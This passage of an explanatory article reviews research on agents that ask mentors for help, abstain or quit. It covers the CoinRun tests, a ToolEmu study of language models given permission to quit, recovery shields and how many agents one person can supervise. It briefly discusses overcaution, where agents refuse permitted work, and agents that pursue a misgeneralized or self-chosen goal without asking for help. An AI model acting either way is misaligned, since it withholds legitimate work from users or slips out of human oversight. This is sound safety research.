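The coffee robot could not learn from any of these methods whether it may break the vase, but it could learn this from a mentor. Plaut and colleagues model an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, is never reset, and can make permanent mistakes. At any step, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state.

The agent can't ask about everything, so it has to apply old answers to new states. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. The key assumption, local generalization, is that for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

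$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Using the answer from a similar state therefore adds little risk, and the limit on the added risk grows with the distance between the states. ($L$ is a constant here, unrelated to the one above.)

The algorithm runs an ordinary learner that proposes an action at each step. If the mentor has recommended that action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The agent also occasionally asks at random so that the learner keeps improving.

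Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. They describe this as possibly the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment where mistakes may be permanent. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

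A low average risk per step is not enough for safety, because an extra 0.1% risk of disaster at every step gives a 63% chance of disaster over 1,000 steps. An agent that knows it will run for longer sets a stricter threshold $\varepsilon$ for what counts as familiar, so its total extra risk provably shrinks towards zero as the run length grows.

An agent can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. The bound on the number of questions it asks grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the bound allows questions on about 3% of steps if $n=1$ and 53% if $n=10$.

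Local generalization can also fail at a sharp boundary. Flying ten metres north may be safe when the agent is 11 metres outside the no-fly zone but forbidden when it is nine metres outside. Plaut and colleagues describe a similar case where the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They argue that a good description of the situation would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The agent must be able to measure how far its current state is from earlier ones, though it doesn't need the description itself. The proof assumes that it measures this distance perfectly, which Plaut acknowledges is unrealistic.

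### Knowing when to ask

In the earlier paper *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to avoid states they couldn't leave and to call for help if they entered one anyway, for example after a robot arm had pushed an object off a table. This helps keep a robot working, but the call comes too late to prevent damage if the object is a vase.

To ask for help in time, an agent has to notice that its situation is new. Plaut and others tested this in CoinRun, with an agent that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. In new levels with the coin in random places, the agent could hand control to a mentor at any step for the rest of the level. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask, and varied how often each rule asked, from rarely to often. As a baseline, the agent asked for help at the start of a randomly chosen share of levels.

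Two simple rules for when to ask for help did best. In one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and in the other it asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including one that compares several networks, did no better than this random baseline.

A rule that ignores the situation did so well because it makes the agent ask more often in levels that take longer. With a 1% chance of asking per step, the agent has asked by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 200 in 87%. An agent still running after 200 steps has probably missed the coin. But this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal were deadly, the agent would often ask too late. Plaut suggests changing the game in this way as a harder test.

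The detectors may have failed because the change was so small. Every part of the level looked normal, and only the coin, a small yellow object, had moved. An earlier version of the study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), found that asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods based on the agent's internal state asked only after it had already made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so the agent had no way to notice that the coin had moved.

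An agent that knowingly pursued its own goal would have a different reason not to ask for help. Plaut accepts this objection and proposes training agents to be uncertain about their objective, so that asking helps them achieve it. This could be hard, since the CoinRun agent, for example, would have to be uncertain about something it had learned to ignore.

### Declining to act without a mentor

When no mentor is available, an agent can abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has a trained policy and decides at each step whether to use it or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while the reward for using the policy is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The reward for using the policy changes at a limited rate as the situation changes, and it is positive in one fully familiar situation. The agent can measure how far each new situation is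 from that one.

One theorem shows that an agent that always uses its policy in the first situation it meets, however strange, can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough. Another shows that if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. The policy might work perfectly or fail disastrously, and the agent can't find out which without taking the risk. This is the "Heaven or Hell" problem again, with the added option of declining to choose.

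Between these extremes, the algorithm of Liaw and Plaut works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of $\ln T$ for $T$ steps, and divides it into small cells.
2. Outside the region, it always abstains.
3. Inside, it uses the policy in each cell until the results show that the average reward there is negative. From then on it abstains in that cell.

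The algorithm's average regret shrinks to zero when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The region's radius grows slowly, from 9.2 for 10,000 steps to 13.8 for a million, which limits the loss from a single mistake. The agent still makes mistakes, because it learns that a cell is bad by losing reward there. The algorithm is therefore better suited to a company that can absorb moderate losses than to a drone that must never enter the zone.

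The agent's choices also don't affect the situations it meets next, which makes the problem much easier than the drone's. A drawback of abstaining is that it doesn't show what the policy would have done, so the agent never learns whether its caution outside the region was necessary.

### Giving language models permission to quit

Language-model agents usually have no distance to measure, but they can judge in words whether a task looks risky. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling agents that they may quit makes them safer. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, so mistakes do no damage. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

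Each model did every task with three different prompts. One didn't mention quitting, one said that the agent could quit at any time, and one also listed when it must quit, such as when it needed more information to act safely. Compared with the prompt that didn't mention quitting, the average changes were:

| Prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
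| Specified conditions for quitting | +0.40 | −0.03 |

A safety gain of 0.40 is equivalent to 19 of the 144 tasks going from the lowest safety score to the highest. A helpfulness loss of 0.03 is equivalent to between one and two tasks going from the highest helpfulness score to the lowest. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models had the largest safety gains, averaging 0.64, though some also lost more helpfulness than the open models did.

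The specified conditions were surprisingly strict, requiring the agent to quit if it could not "rule out negative consequences" for any action it might take next. Taken literally, this rule would stop almost any task that involves sending an email. Helpfulness hardly fell, so the models evidently treated the rule as an instruction to use judgment.

The experiment lacks an important baseline, a prompt that only tells the agent to be careful. The specified prompt does this and also gives the agent a way out. Asking for care might account for much of the gain, since Gupta and colleagues found that a short safety reminder reduced unsafe tool calls in all five of their models. Plaut, one of the experiment's researchers, says the team plans to add this comparison.

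The result also comes from a single benchmark. Although helpfulness fell only slightly on average there, agents may still refuse sensitive but permitted work, as other tests have found. An unsure agent also doesn't always have to quit. If it doesn't know which of two files to delete, for example, it could ask the user.

### When stopping is dangerous

Quitting and abstaining are safe only if nothing bad happens when the agent does nothing. For example, stopping a car in a freeway lane can cause a crash, and stopping an insulin pump can let a patient's glucose rise dangerously.

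The fallback therefore has to bring the agent to safety, and the agent needs to know in advance whether the fallback will work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield that works like a predictive safety filter but learns from experience how the system moves. The agent follows its learned policy only while a backup controller is likely enough to return it to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

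The risks permitted at each step add up over a run. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the shield can allow only 0.001% per step. The designer also has to supply the backup controller and the safe region around which it works.

Suppose a car's sensors may fail at any moment and its backup system can then drive safely for 20 seconds, which is 500 metres at 25 m/s. If the road ahead has no shoulder for 800 metres, a failure in the first 300 metres of that stretch would leave the car stranded in a lane, even if the backup system worked as designed. To be safe, the car must either stay off that stretch or slow the traffic behind it, and it must do so before the sensors fail.

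An agent that asks for help still needs a fallback while it waits. A car at 30 m/s travels 300 metres in the ten seconds a remote operator might take to understand the situation. Plaut therefore recommends that agents act cautiously until help arrives, but this works only if the cautious action is safe.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and people may be too slow to check every action before it happens. A second AI system could do the checking, but it might also fail in unfamiliar situations. Plaut argues that one person could supervise many agents if the agents asked for help only when they needed it.

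How many agents one person can help depends on how often they ask and how quickly they need an answer. Suppose each agent asks once an hour and each request takes three minutes on average. One person could in theory handle 20 agents, but would have no time to spare. In a standard queueing model with requests at random times, the average wait before the person starts on a request is three minutes with ten agents and 27 minutes with 18. A coffee robot can wait that long before moving a vase, but a car in a live traffic lane needs an answer sooner.

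The queueing model is also optimistic, because it assumes requests are independent. A snowstorm, a new kind of road closure or a software update can put every car in a fleet into an unfamiliar situation at the same time. If 18 cars asked for help at once, the last would wait about 51 minutes. Sharing the mentor's answers among similar agents would shorten the queue, if the agents could tell which situations were alike.

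Plaut concedes that asking for help may become unworkable when there are too many agents per supervisor. He thinks developers shouldn't deploy agents in high-stakes work unless people can at least partly supervise them. But he expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to deploy agents without supervision anyway, and says this is one reason to study agents that can be cautious on their own.
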